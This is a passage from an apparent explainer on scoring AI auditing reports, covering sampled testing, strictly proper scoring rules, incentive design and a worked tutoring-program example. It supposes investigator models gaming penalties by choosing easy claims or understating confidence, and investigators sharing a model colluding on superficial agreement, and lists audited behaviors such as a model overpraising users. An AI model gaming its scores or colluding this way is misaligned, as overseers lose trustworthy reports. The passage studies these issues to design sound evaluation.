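A random sample can give some claims a higher chance of selection than others. If a batch has 100 safety claims and 400 formatting claims, the team could test 30% of the first group and 5% of the second, or 50 claims in all. It then divides each correction by the claim's chance of selection, so each tested formatting claim counts for 20 claims and each tested safety claim for about three. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) extends this approach by using the cheap model to choose where costly labels would help most.

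Most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't affect which test is chosen next, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes. Newer methods relax this assumption, but a team without a statistician is safer drawing the whole sample at once.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The same tests can reward an investigator for stating its confidence honestly. The investigator attaches a probability to each claim before submitting the report, and pays a penalty on each tested claim:

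penalty = (stated probability − result)²

The result is 1 if the claim passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose the investigator believes that a claim has a 60% chance of passing. If it says 60%, the penalty is 0.16 when the claim passes and 0.36 when it fails, or 0.24 on average. If it says 90%, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.81, or 0.33 on average. For a belief q and a stated probability r:

expected penalty = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

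The investigator can't change the first part by misstating its confidence, and the second part is zero only if it reports its actual belief. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) calls a rule with this property strictly proper, meaning that an honest answer has a better expected score than any other. A penalty equal to the distance between the stated probability and the result is not strictly proper. Under that rule, an investigator that is 60% confident would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% but only 0.40 for saying 100%.

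Testing a random tenth of the claims makes the expected penalty ten times smaller but doesn't change which probability is best to state. But the team can't choose claims based on their stated probabilities unless it adjusts the penalties. If it tests only claims rated 80% or higher, an investigator can avoid every penalty by never stating a probability above 79%.

Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a related problem in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, where experts predict the results of several possible actions. Only predictions about the chosen action can be tested, so experts may gain by misreporting their beliefs. According to *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), the standard solution gives every action some chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) uses that chance to calculate scores. Similarly, a grading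 team that tests half of the confident claims and a tenth of the others can multiply the penalties by 2 and 10, respectively.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies how to reward students for grading each other's essays carefully. If students are rewarded for agreeing with each other, they can all base their grades on length or spelling without reading the essays carefully. Gao and colleagues show that a simpler system gives stronger incentives with fewer trusted grades. With some probability, a teaching assistant also grades the essay, and the student's reward depends on agreement with that grade. Otherwise, the student gets a fixed reward. If several investigators were rewarded for agreeing with each other, those that share the same model could agree on something superficial even more easily than students.

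Random testing can still reward careful work too little. Suppose an investigator can say 50% without checking a claim, for an expected penalty of 0.25, or check it and become 90% sure that it is true or that it is false, for an expected penalty of 0.09. Checking lowers the expected penalty by 0.16 if the team is certain to test the claim, but by only 0.016 if the chance of a test is one in ten. If the effort of checking outweighs that reduction, the investigator's best strategy is to skip the check and honestly say 50%. The team can restore the incentive by making each penalty ten times larger. The rule also assumes that the investigator tries to keep its average penalty low. If only the top entry on a leaderboard wins anything, gambling on extreme probabilities may be a better strategy.

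### Importance, coverage and untestable claims

An investigator can keep its average penalty low by choosing easy claims. If it says with 99% confidence that the model answers French questions in French, its expected penalty is about 0.01. If it reports a 60% chance that it has found dangerous behavior, its expected penalty is 0.24, so it would score better by leaving the finding out, even though most readers would want to know. It also receives no penalty for behaviors it misses altogether.

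The penalty also wouldn't apply to claims that no test can settle, such as claim 5 of the five-claim report ("generally well aligned"), so the team should count those claims as failed.

### A score for the five-claim report

Suppose a school is choosing a tutoring program and wants to use the five-claim report. The school first rates, from 0 to 1, how important each claim would be if true. The team marks claim 5 as failed and rewrites the other four so that a test can show whether each is true. The judge accepts all four.

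Suppose a report has four claims, all true except claim 3, and the team can run only two tests, so it picks two claims at random. Of the six possible pairs, the three that include claim 3 give a corrected score of 50%, and the other three give 100%. The average over all six is the correct score, 75%, but no single pair gives that score. The method therefore works for a large batch but not for one short report. Similarly, if the 500 claims in the earlier example came from 125 reports with four claims each, about two thirds of those reports wouldn't contain any tested claims. The estimate of 58% would then describe the investigator's usual accuracy, not the accuracy of any one report.

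The school has to act on this report, so the team tests all four claims:

| Claim | Stated probability | Result | Penalty | Importance to the school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shorter answers for beginners | 95% | True | 0.00 | 0.9 |
| 2. Overpraises users' writing | 80% | True | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 3. Avoids criticizing its developer | 70% | False | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| 4. Different politics in French | 60% | True | 0.16 | 0.4 |

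The average penalty is 0.17. Saying 50% every time would have given a penalty of 0.25, so the stated probabilities are somewhat informative. If claim 5 counts as a failure, three of the five claims are true, or 60%. The three true claims have an average importance of 0.7. To measure coverage, the team has to estimate how many behaviors there are to find. If it estimates 15, the report covers 20% of them.

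A second investigator reports ten formatting habits of the same target. Nine are true, which gives it 90% for truth and 60% for coverage, but the school rates each of them at only 0.2 for importance. The ranking now depends on the weights:

| Weights for truth, coverage and importance | Five-claim report | Formatting report |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 40%, 10% and 50% | 0.61 | 0.52 |

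Both sets of weights look reasonable, but they rank different reports first. The coverage grade also depends on a guess about how many behaviors the target has. If it has 30 instead of 15, equal weights give both reports the same score, 0.47. Earlier estimates of this number varied by more than a factor of two, so a small lead in a combined score means very little.

The school might find it easier to set a penalty for failed claims than to choose three weights. It could add up the importance of the true claims and subtract a fixed penalty for each failed one. The five-claim report then scores 2.1 minus two penalties, and the formatting report scores 1.8 minus one. The five-claim report is better if the penalty is below 0.3, a third of the value of learning that beginners get shorter answers. The school should set the penalty before it sees the results, because afterward it could choose one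 that makes its favorite report win.
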